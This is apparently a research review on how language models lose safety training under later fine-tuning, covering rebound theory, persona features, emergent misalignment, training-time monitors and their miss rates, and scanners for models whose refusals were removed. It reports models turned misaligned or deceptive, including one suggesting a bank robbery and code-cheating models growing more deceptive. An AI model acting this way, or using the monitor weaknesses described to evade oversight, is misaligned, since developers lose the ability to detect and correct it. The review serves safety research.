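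The most direct later test of elasticity appeared to find it at first, but not after longer training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in how their pretraining data described AI systems. All the models received the same training as assistants, including about 150,000 safety examples, and then further benign training. The researchers measured how often each model chose the misaligned option in short scenarios, such as whether to deceive its developers. An earlier draft reported that, after about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and programming questions, two of the four models had returned to the misalignment rates of their base versions, and presented this as the first evidence of elasticity with realistic safety data. The researchers then trained the models on 728 million tokens of a slightly different mixture, and the models stayed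 about as misaligned as they had been before the benign training. A note added to the draft says the original trend was probably "mostly reading tea leaves". The project lacked the resources to run several random seeds per model, which may explain the mistake. It also tested choices between two options rather than refusals of harmful requests, so the negative result doesn't show that refusals are safe from drift.

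### Rebound and driving forces

Where elasticity compares whole datasets, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculate what a single training step does. They define an alignment score, S, as the probability that a model gives an aligned answer to a prompt drawn from some collection:

S = average over prompts of [ Σ P(answer | prompt), summed over aligned answers ]

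In practice, a judge model labels each answer as aligned or not. If the prompts are harmful requests and "aligned" means safe, S is the share of requests that get a safe answer, or roughly 1 minus the harmful-compliance rate.

The mathematics is easiest to follow when each answer is a single token and training on one token has no side effects on similar ones. Let aᵢ be the probability of token i among the model's safe answers, hᵢ its probability among the harmful answers, and pᵢ its frequency in the new training data. One step with learning rate η then changes the score by approximately

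ΔS = η · S(1 − S) · [ Σ(aᵢ − hᵢ)pᵢ − S·Σaᵢ² + (1 − S)·Σhᵢ² ]

The term with p is the driving force. It raises the score when the new data resemble the model's safe answers more than its harmful ones, and lowers it in the opposite case. The terms with squares are the rebound force, which doesn't depend on the new data. It arises because each training step raises the probability of the tokens found in the data and lowers the probability of those the model already favours. If the model gives mostly safe answers, this makes those answers less likely.

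The sum of squares measures how narrow a distribution is. Take two models that answer safely 90% of the time and whose harmful answers are spread evenly over ten tokens, so that Σhᵢ² is 0.1. The narrow model's safe answers consist of one token with a probability of 0.9 and another with 0.1, which gives

Σaᵢ² = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82

The broad model spreads its safe answers evenly over ten tokens, which gives

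Σaᵢ² = 10 × 0.01 = 0.10

The rebound forces are then

narrow: −0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.728

broad: −0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.080

With a learning rate of 0.1 and training data that contain none of these tokens, one step lowers the narrow model's safety by 0.66 percentage points and the broad model's by 0.07. A test that only counted refusals would not distinguish the two models.

The factor S(1 − S) slows these changes in a model that is almost perfectly safe. If the narrow model started at 99% instead of 90%, the rebound force would be slightly stronger, but the first step would lower S by only 0.08 points. Early on, such a model could be under a strong rebound force while its refusal rate hardly moved, which is a reason to look for drift in something other than behaviour.

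Despite its name, the rebound force is calculated without reference to the pretrained model. The force disappears when S·Σaᵢ² equals (1 − S)·Σhᵢ². In the example, this happens when the narrow model is safe 11% of the time and the broad one 50%, regardless of how either behaved before safety training. The earlier model affects the force only through the distributions that remain from it. If the training data exactly matched the model's own answers, the driving force would cancel the rebound force and the score would stay the same on average.

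For real models, Huang and colleagues add up these effects over every token position in an answer. They also include a matrix, called a kernel, that describes how much a training step on one text affects the model's predictions on another. The derivation assumes that the kernel stays fairly stable during fine-tuning. It covers ordinary training on example answers but not DPO.

The forces are too complex to measure in a full-sized model, so Huang and colleagues tested their consequences and call the results "consistency evidence". For the safety experiments, they took pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, taught them to follow instructions with Alpaca, and trained them on safe answers to 8,192 prompts from BeaverTails. Training on unsafe answers then quickly returned the models to their original level of safety, no matter how long the safe training had lasted. Similarly, models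 misaligned by training on harmful advice recovered within a few steps of training on good advice. Both results are what one would expect from a force that opposes the model's current behavior, though in both cases the new data pushed in the same direction as that force.

In a more specific test, Huang and colleagues varied how narrow the safety data was. They prepared four kinds of safe answer to the same set of harmful prompts: one fixed refusal sentence, ten stock refusals, full answers from Qwen3-8B, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on narrower safety data lost their safety faster, even when compared from the same starting level of safety. This held both for harmful later training and for later training on Alpaca.

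The Alpaca result matters most for benign fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues chose Alpaca because it has little to do with safety, so it should produce almost no driving force and leave the rebound force to act alone. That separation is doubtful because Alpaca consists of helpful answers, which may push a model toward answering everything, and these models had already trained on it at the start. All four versions shared that history, so it doesn't readily explain why the narrow ones did worse. Response length might explain it, because a one-sentence refusal gives a model much less text to learn from than a full answer does. Still, the experiment suggests that developers could easily measure how much a model's refusals vary before any later fine-tuning. Perin and colleagues' weight measurements offer weak support for the value of variety, as safety training tended to last better in the copies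 where it was spread over more pieces.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* also links narrow training to fragility, in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The study varied the share of fine-tuning data in a mixture with pretraining data, then trained the model on pretraining data alone. At each step of this return, it split the change in the fine-tuning loss into two parts:

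change in loss ≈ g · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H Δ

Here Δ is the change in the weights, g is the slope of the loss, and H describes its curvature. The curvature term can raise the loss even when the slope term is zero, just as a sideways step from the level floor of a narrow ravine leads steeply uphill. The curvature term mattered more when the fine-tuning data had been more concentrated, and the sharp curvature lay along the direction in which the model was returning. Training can therefore erase a behaviour without directly opposing it, which fits Springer and colleagues' argument that updates can start out harmless to safety and still end up damaging it.

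### Faster learning the second time

Safety training changes both how often a model answers safely and which safe answers it favours. Later training may reverse the frequency without reversing the preferences. If some of the preferences survive, Huang and colleagues' theory predicts that the same safety data will overlap more with the model's safe answers the next time it is used, making the driving force stronger. A simple return to the earlier model would not have this effect.

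To test this, they trained models on safe answers, reversed the training, and then repeated the safe training. They always began the repeat from a checkpoint whose safety was within half a percentage point of its original level, so no model started out noticeably safer. Models with longer initial safety training became safe again faster. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews and with emergent misalignment, though for misalignment the starting checkpoint matched the original level only to within 3 points because the test had just 44 prompts. A model that no longer appears broadly misaligned can therefore become misaligned again after a few steps of harmful training.

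A model's behaviour can revert fully after safety training while the model itself reverts only partly, as the probabilities of the original safe answers show. In Gemma-2-2B, the typical probability per token of these answers was about 25% before any safety training. After behaviour had fully reversed, it was 32% in the model given 128 steps of safety training and 35% in the model given 1,024 steps. All three random seeds gave these figures. The comparison with 25% is slightly inexact because the starting model had not trained on these prompts, but that doesn't explain the difference between short and long safety training. Ji and colleagues use a closely related measure of fit, so the result qualifies their claim of elasticity by a standard close to their own.

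### A direction built from training history

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) looks for drift back toward the earlier model in a model's activations. Its hypothesis is that large early phases of training establish the dominant behaviour and safety training moves the model only a short distance from it, so later fine-tuning would tend to carry the model back. Nobody can observe the whole range of early behaviour directly, so the paper uses a stand-in for the earlier state, which it calls a "witness". The reversion direction points toward this witness. It comes from the model's training history, so finding it doesn't require knowing which activations produce refusals.

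The measurement is the cosine between this direction and the drift, which is the change in the activations since later fine-tuning began.

Suppose a network computes just two numbers, which average (5, 5) in the safety-trained model and (1, 2) in the earlier one. The simplest reversion direction is the earlier average minus the safety-trained average, or (−4, −3). If later fine-tuning moves the average to (5, 4), the drift is (0, −1). The cosine between the drift and the reversion direction is 0.6, which means the model has moved partly back toward its earlier state and partly to the side.

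In the paper's main experiments, the cosine was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 at both step 20 and step 100. Squaring the cosine gives the share of the drift's squared length that lies along the direction, which rose from about 18% to 42%. More than half therefore lay in other directions, but the drift pointed partly back toward the earlier model from the first update.

The paper compared its measured cosines with those of uniformly random directions in activation space. All 24 measurements, taken from various runs and steps, exceeded the 99th percentile of the random cosines. This rules out pure chance but is an easy standard to meet. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, typical for an 8-billion-parameter model, 99% of random cosines are below about 0.04. Training doesn't move activations at random, however. Ponkshe and colleagues found that even mathematical and harmful training change the weights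 in overlapping ways, so two unrelated kinds of training might also produce a substantial cosine in activations. A direction toward another model with a different training history would be a harder comparison.

The blocking experiment is more informative. When the researchers prevented movement along the reversion direction during fine-tuning, the model ended at 8.5% harmfulness instead of 19.0% and learned its new task almost as well. That 10.5-point reduction is at least 55% of the average increase, since harmfulness can't have risen by more than 19 points without blocking. The uncertainty is considerable, at ±4 points for the unblocked runs and ±1.5 for the blocked ones, but the ranges don't overlap.

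This supports the claim that the drift causes part of the reversion, at least in these experiments. However, blocking changed the final cosine from 0.65 to −0.21, while perfect blocking would have left it at zero. The model ended up moving away from its earlier state, so some of the benefit may have come from a push in the safe direction. The paper doesn't claim that this direction is the only one that matters for safety, and about 8% of answers were still harmful with the movement blocked.

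In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) separately test directions defined by refusal instead of history. They represent refusal as a small subspace spanned by several directions and measure how far it turns during fine-tuning. With a single direction, this measure would be 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine between its old and new positions. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, the subspace turned steadily away from its original position, and harmful requests activated the original refusal directions less and less. Harmful compliance rose at the same time, but any two quantities that change steadily during a run will appear to move together, so this alone is weak evidence that the drift caused the rise.

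Asif and Amiri then penalized changes inside the refusal subspace. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns small edits to its activations. The penalty is the squared size of the part of each edit that falls in the subspace. The fine-tuned models complied with about as few harmful requests as the originals and performed competitively on their new tasks. The same kind of editing without the penalty had quickly damaged refusal in the ten-example experiment, so the penalty, rather than the unchanged weights, probably protects refusal.

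Evidence from the weights seems to conflict with the blocking experiment. Yang, Zhang and colleagues defined an alignment direction as the difference in weights between a safe model and an unaligned one. Changes along this direction largely preserved safety, whereas changes perpendicular to it quickly destroyed it. They picture safety as a narrow basin that a model leaves by its sides. The two findings need not contradict each other, because the relation between weights and activations is far from simple, and a perpendicular change in the weights can still move the activations back toward an earlier state. But a forecaster cannot expect to get the same answer from measuring the return in the weights as from measuring it in the activations.

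### Whether early drift tells models apart

A drift that appears in every run can't help predict which models will keep their safety training, though it may still be useful for a defence. The cosines in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* varied by only about 0.05 either way after the first update and 0.02 at step 20. If models that keep their refusals also reach a cosine of 0.65, the measurement will flag them too. A cosine also doesn't measure distance, so a model that has barely moved can score as high as one that has moved a long way.

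The distance a model drifts is not enough on its own to show whether fine-tuning is making it harmful. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports 24 runs in which four models were fine-tuned either on dangerous advice about extreme sports or on harmless answers to the same questions. The dangerous answers produced misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, and the harmless ones at most 0.46%. Yet in the Llama and Qwen models, the harmless runs drifted 72% and 65% as far as the dangerous ones, so an alarm based on distance would have had little margin to tell the two apart.

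The paper's own monitor, which also used the direction of the drift along various character traits, did better. Its predicted misalignment for the harmless runs was 21% of the figure for the dangerous runs in Llama and 39% in Qwen. (Persona features, another proposed early warning, also depend on what is changing as well as how much.) But the paper's runs concern emergent misalignment from harmful advice, so they don't show whether the direction of drift can distinguish a benign run that will undo refusals from one that won't.

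The studies therefore support the three claims to very different degrees.

| Study | Drift exists | Drift causes part of the reversion | Early drift tells models apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Tested through behaviour and training loss | Not tested separately from harmful data | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues | Tested through behaviour and answer probabilities | Tested indirectly, by varying the safety data | Not tested |
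| *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* | Tested in activations | Tested by blocking the direction | Not tested |
| Asif and Amiri | Tested in activations | Tested by penalizing changes to refusal directions | Not tested |
| *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* | Tested in fine-tuning runs with harmful and harmless answers | Not tested in the matched runs | Distance alone was a poor guide to emergent misalignment |

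Cao and colleagues' models are an obvious place to start filling in the last column. An early measurement of the reversion direction would be useful only if it differed clearly between Llama-3.1-8B's Alpaca and GSM8K runs before refusals began to disappear, which happens in fewer than 25 steps.

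## Early-warning signals during training, and one that did not replicate

An early-warning signal during training should appear before the model's behaviour changes, or at least take fewer resources to check than an ordinary behavioural test. Researchers have proposed two such signals for emergent misalignment: a feature inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that responds to toxic personas, and a sudden turn in the direction of a very small LoRA adapter's weights. There is fairly strong evidence that the feature helps cause misalignment, but much weaker evidence that it gives advance warning. A second group tracked the adapter's turns through repeated training and found that they did not consistently accompany changes in behaviour.

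### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. (This OpenAI team is separate from the Wang and colleagues who scored single training examples.) Each dataset had about 6,000 examples and made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for instance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

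To find out what had changed inside the model, the team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They gave the original and the fine-tuned models the same 44 test prompts, averaged each feature's activation over the tokens, and calculated

change = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

They kept the 1,000 features that had risen most. A feature can rise without affecting behaviour, so they added each one's direction to the original model's activations to see whether the model's answers became misaligned. For the most promising features, they then checked whether subtracting the direction made the misaligned models behave better. Ten features passed both tests. The most powerful, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules.

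The rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and activations on a single prompt could be enough to tell them apart. But the team had chosen the feature partly because it rose in these same misaligned models, so this is not external validation. They report that they could have found the most relevant features using any one of the misaligned models, which makes a lucky choice less likely. Even so, all the models were versions of GPT-4o, and most of the bad data came from the same process.

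The claim of early warning is based on experiments in which Wang and colleagues trained separate models on 6,000 examples each, varying the share that were bad. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature's activation had already risen substantially when 5% of the examples were bad, while the measured misalignment was still 0%.

The feature therefore responded to a smaller share of bad data than the behavioural test did, but this doesn't show that it rises earlier within a training run, because the comparison was between finished models trained on different mixtures. The model trained on 5% bad data scored 0% on the behavioural test, so a threshold low enough to flag it would flag a model that counts as aligned by the team's own test. Whether that is an early warning or a false alarm depends on what the model would do after more training of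 the same kind.

The feature's lead may also partly reflect the test's limited sensitivity. If a test finds no misaligned answers among 400, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. Domingues and colleagues found that a low overall rate can hide large shifts in individual behaviours. In OpenAI's code mixtures, the score on a direct check for insecure code rose above its normal level before the broad misalignment score did. A fair trial would compare the feature with a similar direct check.

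Models that learned to cheat on programming tests provide better evidence that the feature can reveal something the main test misses. GPT-4o scored 0% for misalignment after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of this cheating, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. Other tests showed that the cheating model had become more deceptive. The feature was less informative about models trained on answers written by people. Some of these models gave misaligned and partly garbled answers after 5 to 10 training steps, while the feature stayed fairly inactive. The team thinks this is a different problem from emergent misalignment, but an alarm based on the feature alone would have missed it.

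The feature may also help before training starts. The team added its direction to the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model predicted the answers in each dataset. Prediction improved on every set of incorrect advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. Training could therefore fit the incorrect advice better by strengthening the toxic persona. This counts as a forecast because it comes before training, but the team evaluated it on whether it identified incorrect data, which a careful reader could often do too. They did not test whether it predicted how misaligned each dataset would make the model.

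Just 35 steps of retraining on secure code, with four examples per step, reduced misaligned answers from the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But after the health training, the toxic persona feature's activity remained above its original level, and the model was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. This leftover activity could matter, because Huang and colleagues found that a model that no longer looks misaligned can become misaligned again within a few steps. A useful test would be whether models with more leftover activity relapse faster.

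### Holding a persona out of training

A feature is more likely to be a reliable warning sign if misalignment depends on it. Nadaf tested this by keeping the activations out of the shared persona subspace during harmful fine-tuning. For comparison, Nadaf did the same with a random subspace, and added the persona subspace to the original model without fine-tuning.

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
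|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with a random subspace of the same rank removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added at increasing strength | 0% to 45.4% |

The fine-tuning results for the persona subspace cover three random seeds and 2,100 answers. The effect of removing the subspace depended heavily on timing. Removing it from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so the persona seems more important for learning the behaviour than for expressing it.

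The result is harder to interpret because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Its score for that behaviour fell from 0.90 to zero, so the model may have lost the ability to play any bad character. The score and the misalignment rate also come from the same judge's ratings, so they are not independent. The random subspace is an imperfect comparison because it had the same number of dimensions but may have carried much less of the model's normal activity.

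Other groups have found smaller or less lasting effects. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, roughly halved broad misalignment in Qwen2.5 by removing a persona direction. Nadaf reports that in another of their experiments, pushing a 7-billion-parameter model away from the direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to training compensating for the push. They ran only one seed per condition, but the result suggests that pushing a model away from the direction can't be assumed to reduce misalignment.

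Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used sparse autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B. They selected features much as OpenAI did and added a penalty whenever fine-tuning moved one of them in the misaligned direction:

total loss = ordinary training loss + λ · penalty

With a large λ, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of harmful data. Performance on the narrow task fell by only about 4%, far less than with Nadaf's intervention. But misalignment could return with longer training, apparently through other features or layers. A penalized feature is therefore unreliable as an alarm, because it may stay low while misalignment develops elsewhere.

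### Persona signals as alarms in other models

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have tested the toxic persona feature itself as an early-warning signal on new models. GPT-4o's weights are not public, so other groups have to look for similar features in open models.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports such features in four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, the feature with the largest effect made 16% of answers misaligned, compared with 25% after fine-tuning. A feature's increase during fine-tuning did not indicate how strongly it affected behaviour, so a developer would have to repeat the steering experiments in each new model to choose which features to watch. The study compared finished models, so it supports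 OpenAI's explanation but does not test whether the features give early warning during training.

Watching only the features that rise may also miss part of the change. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at the features that had fallen most and found several that could make a misaligned model behave well again when strengthened.

The closest outside test of a persona alarm during training is *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Its monitor measures how far a model's activations have drifted along seven trait directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A statistical model uses these measurements to predict the misalignment rate, and the alarm goes off when the prediction exceeds 6%. The researchers calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with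 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning their measured misalignment rate was above 6%.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Overall size of the LoRA update | 50.2% | 16.7% |

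The poor result for sparse autoencoder features is weak evidence about OpenAI's feature, because the researchers trained new autoencoders for this comparison and did not single out features that control misalignment. With a different statistical model, the same features ranked the checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.975, but still missed 42% of the dangerous ones because of where the threshold was set.

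Even the best monitor gave almost no advance warning. It went off before misalignment crossed 6% in four of the 24 dangerous runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. All five of its false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, which suggests that it sometimes detected a real change early. But its calibration did not transfer reliably to other models. Without recalibration, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and after recalibration it still missed 16.4% of them.

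A short lead matters less if developers save checkpoints often. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes models trained on insecure code, with checkpoints saved every five steps. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. A developer could therefore run an ordinary behavioural test on the saved checkpoints and return to the last safe one without losing much of what the model had learned. An internal alarm would still be useful for deciding which checkpoints to test, since it could do so with little compute. For that purpose, a low miss rate matters more than a long lead.

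### A sudden turn in a small adapter

The second proposed signal comes from the weights. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a rank-1 LoRA adapter is enough to make a model broadly misaligned. At rank 1, each of the adapter's two matrices is a single vector, so its changes during training are easy to track. The paper reported a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour, together with a sudden rotation of the adapter.

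Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe how to measure the rotation. Let v(t) be one of the adapter's vectors at step t. The measurement compares its positions five steps earlier and five steps later, both relative to its current position:

rotation(t) = cosine of the angle between v(t−5) − v(t) and v(t+5) − v(t)

Suppose the vector has two numbers and moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 0). The differences from the middle point are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which point in opposite directions, so the cosine is −1. If the vector ends at (1, 1) instead, the turn is a right angle and the cosine is 0. If it goes back to (0, 0), the cosine is +1. A sudden turn therefore shows up as a peak. The measurement at step 200 needs the weights from step 205, so an alarm based on it is at least five steps late.

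Rao and colleagues tracked this signal in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct through three phases of training: bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. They also ran the phases in the order good, bad, good. Besides the rank-1 adapter, they trained a rank-32 adapter. To test behaviour, they collected 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions.

In the first phase of bad advice, the rank-1 adapter turned sharply at about step 200, so the rotation reappeared. The later phases had no comparable spike. The path had many peaks and troughs during training on both good and bad advice, and these grew larger from one phase to the next. An alarm based on the peaks would often have gone off while the model was learning good advice.

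Rao and colleagues also report that the turn at step 200 did not match any change in the misalignment rate. However, the turn occurred in the rank-1 adapter, while the behavioural results they cite are labelled as coming from the rank-32 adapter. If the label is correct, the comparison mixes two different training runs.

Rao and colleagues also looked at gradient norms, which measure how strongly the training data push on the weights at each step. Turner and colleagues had found a clear spike. The only spike Rao and colleagues saw was near step 200, and they call it spurious, although it came at about the same point as the rotation and might have deserved a closer look. Gradient norms were generally lower during training on good advice than on bad advice. That difference does not establish a link with misaligned behaviour, because it could reflect how well the model already predicted each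 kind of answer.

The replication counts against the rotation as a general warning sign, but it doesn't refute everything Turner and colleagues reported. They studied a model's first shift from aligned to misaligned behaviour, while Rao and colleagues tested repeated cycles, which is a harder test. Rao and colleagues also used one model and mainly one dataset. They examined adapter weights and gradient norms but not the toxic persona feature, so their negative result does not apply to it. Nadaf's experiments give a reason to treat signals in the weights and signals in the activations separately. Removing the persona subspace from the activations prevented misalignment, but blocking changes along the same directions in the weights had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the block.

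### Answer length as a confounder

Rao and colleagues' initial evidence that good training gives fast and lasting protection was confounded by answer length. About 40 examples of good advice removed most of the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through another phase of bad advice. But the good answers, which GPT-4o had written for the experiment, were much longer than the bad ones, and this difference could explain the result.

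When the researchers made the good answers about as long as the bad ones, the realigned model could become misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. According to their abstract, the rapid realignment itself largely disappeared, but in the detailed results they mostly describe the loss of lasting protection. In either case, the original result depended heavily on answer length, which has nothing to do with whether the advice is good.

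Length could have this effect in at least two ways. A longer answer gives the model more text to learn from, so 40 long examples may amount to much more training than 40 short ones. Learning to write long answers may also bring back the style of the original chat model, along with its good behaviour. Rao and colleagues' experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI's realignment in 35 steps could have the same problem. Correct health advice differs from insecure code in length, format and quality, and Rao and colleagues did not repeat OpenAI's experiment. A good check would be to retrain copies of the misaligned model on good and bad answers to the same questions, matched for length, and record the toxic persona feature at every checkpoint. This would show how much of the recovery comes from the quality of the answers, and whether the feature changes before the behaviour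 does.

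## When behaviour and internal structure come apart

An internal signal can warn of reversion only if it changes with the model's behaviour, and in some models it doesn't. A model can stop refusing harmful requests even though its activations still distinguish them from harmless ones. It can also fail a test of dangerous knowledge while it still assigns the highest probability to the right answers. A developer who measures the wrong thing could therefore get a reassuring result from a model that has already lost its safety training.

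### Separation without refusal

People who download a model often can't tell whether somebody has altered its safety training. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a scanner for detecting this, AMS (Activation-based Model Scanner). It measures how many standard deviations separate a model's activations for harmful and harmless content, much as the Geometric Fragility Score does with Cohen's d. The assumption is that safety training creates this separation and that removing the training reduces it.

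The paper tested AMS on 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Some were ordinary chat models, some had only been pretrained, and the rest were versions that refuse less because someone had edited their weights or trained them further. To test the threshold for calling a model intact, the researchers set it using 13 models, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for every model. AMS classified 10 of the 14 correctly, which coin flips would match or beat 9% of the time. The individual measurements were also noisy, with 95% confidence intervals that had a median width of 3.4 standard deviations. Many results crossed the threshold when the researchers resampled the data.

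The researchers then gave each model 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Models with more separation complied less, with a Pearson correlation of −0.546, so separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance between models. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.423, and a score unrelated to compliance would show a correlation at least that strong 13% of the time. Cao and colleagues found a much stronger rank correlation of −0.87, but all their models had gone through the same kind of later fine-tuning, and they kept each original model's probe fixed. AMS is used on models modified in several ways, which affect their internal representations differently.

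| What happened to the model | Separation (standard deviations) | Refusal direction compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training absent or trained away | 0.5 to 1.4 | Not needed for detection |
| Edited weights, Llama-3.1 | 3.33 | Cosine 0.30 |
| Edited weights, Gemma-2-9B | 4.54 | Cosine 0.84 |
| Further training that removed refusals, one model | 5.45 | Preserved |

The model in the last row complied with 97% of harmful requests, but it had the largest separation in the table and its refusal direction had not turned, so AMS would classify it as intact. The Gemma model would also pass a check of separation alone. AMS flags it only because its refusal direction has turned by about 33 degrees.

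According to the paper, measuring activations alone cannot detect the kind of change in the last row. That claim is broader than the evidence supports, because AMS tests only two properties of the activations. A scanner that compared the signals for refusing and complying in the last layers, as Guo and colleagues did, might have detected the model that AMS missed. The case does confirm that measuring recognition alone can miss a loss of refusals.

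### An edit that stays while the behaviour reverts

Measurements of the weights can mislead in a similar way. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations, and developers can build some of these changes into the weights. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, presented at ICLR in 2026, examined whether such edits survive ordinary later training. It tested two edits, one that suppressed refusals and one that shortened answers, in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The later training used either example answers or human feedback. Undoing the first edit brings refusals back, which is the opposite of the usual concern, but the same question arises about what an internal measurement would show.

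The edited behaviour weakened when the training data contradicted it and otherwise lasted. Yet in every condition, training undid less than 2% of the edit itself, even where the behaviour had largely reverted. According to the study, training leaves the edit largely intact and develops other pathways that reduce its effect.

A toy example shows how a model's behaviour can recover while an internal edit stays in place. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is 3a + 1b, where a and b are two internal signals that both equal 1 for a harmful request, so the total is 4. An edit sets the first weight to 0, and the total falls to 1. Later training raises the second weight from 1 to 4, which brings the total back to 4. Inspecting the first weight would show the edit intact, even though the model refuses as much as it did before the edit.

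This complicates the idea of a drift back toward the earlier model. The reversion direction was visible in activations, which can return to an earlier state without the weights doing so. It also suggests another reading of Perin and colleagues' weight ratio, which can fall because later training adds changes outside the safety subspace, even if none of the safety training is undone. A forecaster who watches for the safety edit to shrink may therefore miss a loss of safe behaviour.

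### Masked safety

If refusals can disappear while much of the structure behind them remains, some of the lost behaviour should be easy to recover. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue that this is true of reasoning models, which learn to write out long solutions before answering. (This team is separate from the Li and colleagues who measured how far prompts lie from harmful training data.) They studied two models that DeepSeek made by training a Llama and a Qwen model on such solutions.

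The two models gave harmful answers to 33% and 45% of JailbreakBench requests. Simple changes to the prompt reduced these rates without any training. The most effective change, placing examples of safe answers before the request, cut them to 17% and 23%. On AdvBench, it cut the rate from 29% to 1% in both models. But accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 11 percentage points in each.

Because safety and reasoning seemed to trade off against each other, Li and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that matter for reasoning but not for safe answers. They estimated each part's importance from the size of its weights and the strength of the signals passing through it. When they removed the parts specific to reasoning, both models became clearly safer, while removing a random 20% of the network made no difference. They conclude that training for reasoning masks a safety mechanism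 rather than removing it.

This conclusion has two problems. The data used to identify which parts to keep for safety came from AdvBench, which was also one of the two tests, so the improvement on AdvBench was partly a result of that overlap. More importantly, Li and colleagues note that DeepSeek's models were not made from safety-trained ones. The reasoning training therefore had no earlier safety fine-tuning to mask, and any recovered tendency to refuse must have come from pretraining or from DeepSeek's own data. The experiment shows that a model can have an unused ability to refuse, but not that safety fine-tuning survives later training.

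Guo and colleagues provide a better test, because they did the safety fine-tuning themselves. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 256 extra safety examples and another on about 10,000, after which both copies refused every harmful request. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised compliance with harmful requests to 85.7% in the first copy and 59.6% in the second. Ten safety examples brought compliance back to zero. Even after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 50 safety examples were enough to do this.

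Forcing each answer to begin with an apology such as "I'm sorry" also reduced compliance, from 85.7% to 34.9% in the first copy and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the second. Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed opening contains no knowledge about safety, so the knowledge must still be in the model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any language model will tend to continue an apology with a refusal. The quick recovery has a similar weakness, because ten examples might teach a model to refuse too many requests, and Guo and colleagues' multiple-choice tests of general ability might not reveal this. Their experiment copying activations between models is more direct evidence that the loss happens late in the network.

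Their measurements also show that forecasts of fragility based on curvature can be wrong. They used the Fisher matrix to calculate how sensitive refusals are to small weight changes, and found that safety fine-tuning had reduced the highest sensitivity in most layers by a factor of about 100. By Springer and colleagues' approximation, the same later training should then do about a hundredth of the damage. A developer who took this measurement before later fine-tuning would have expected the safety training to hold up very well, but 100 harmless examples were enough to break it.

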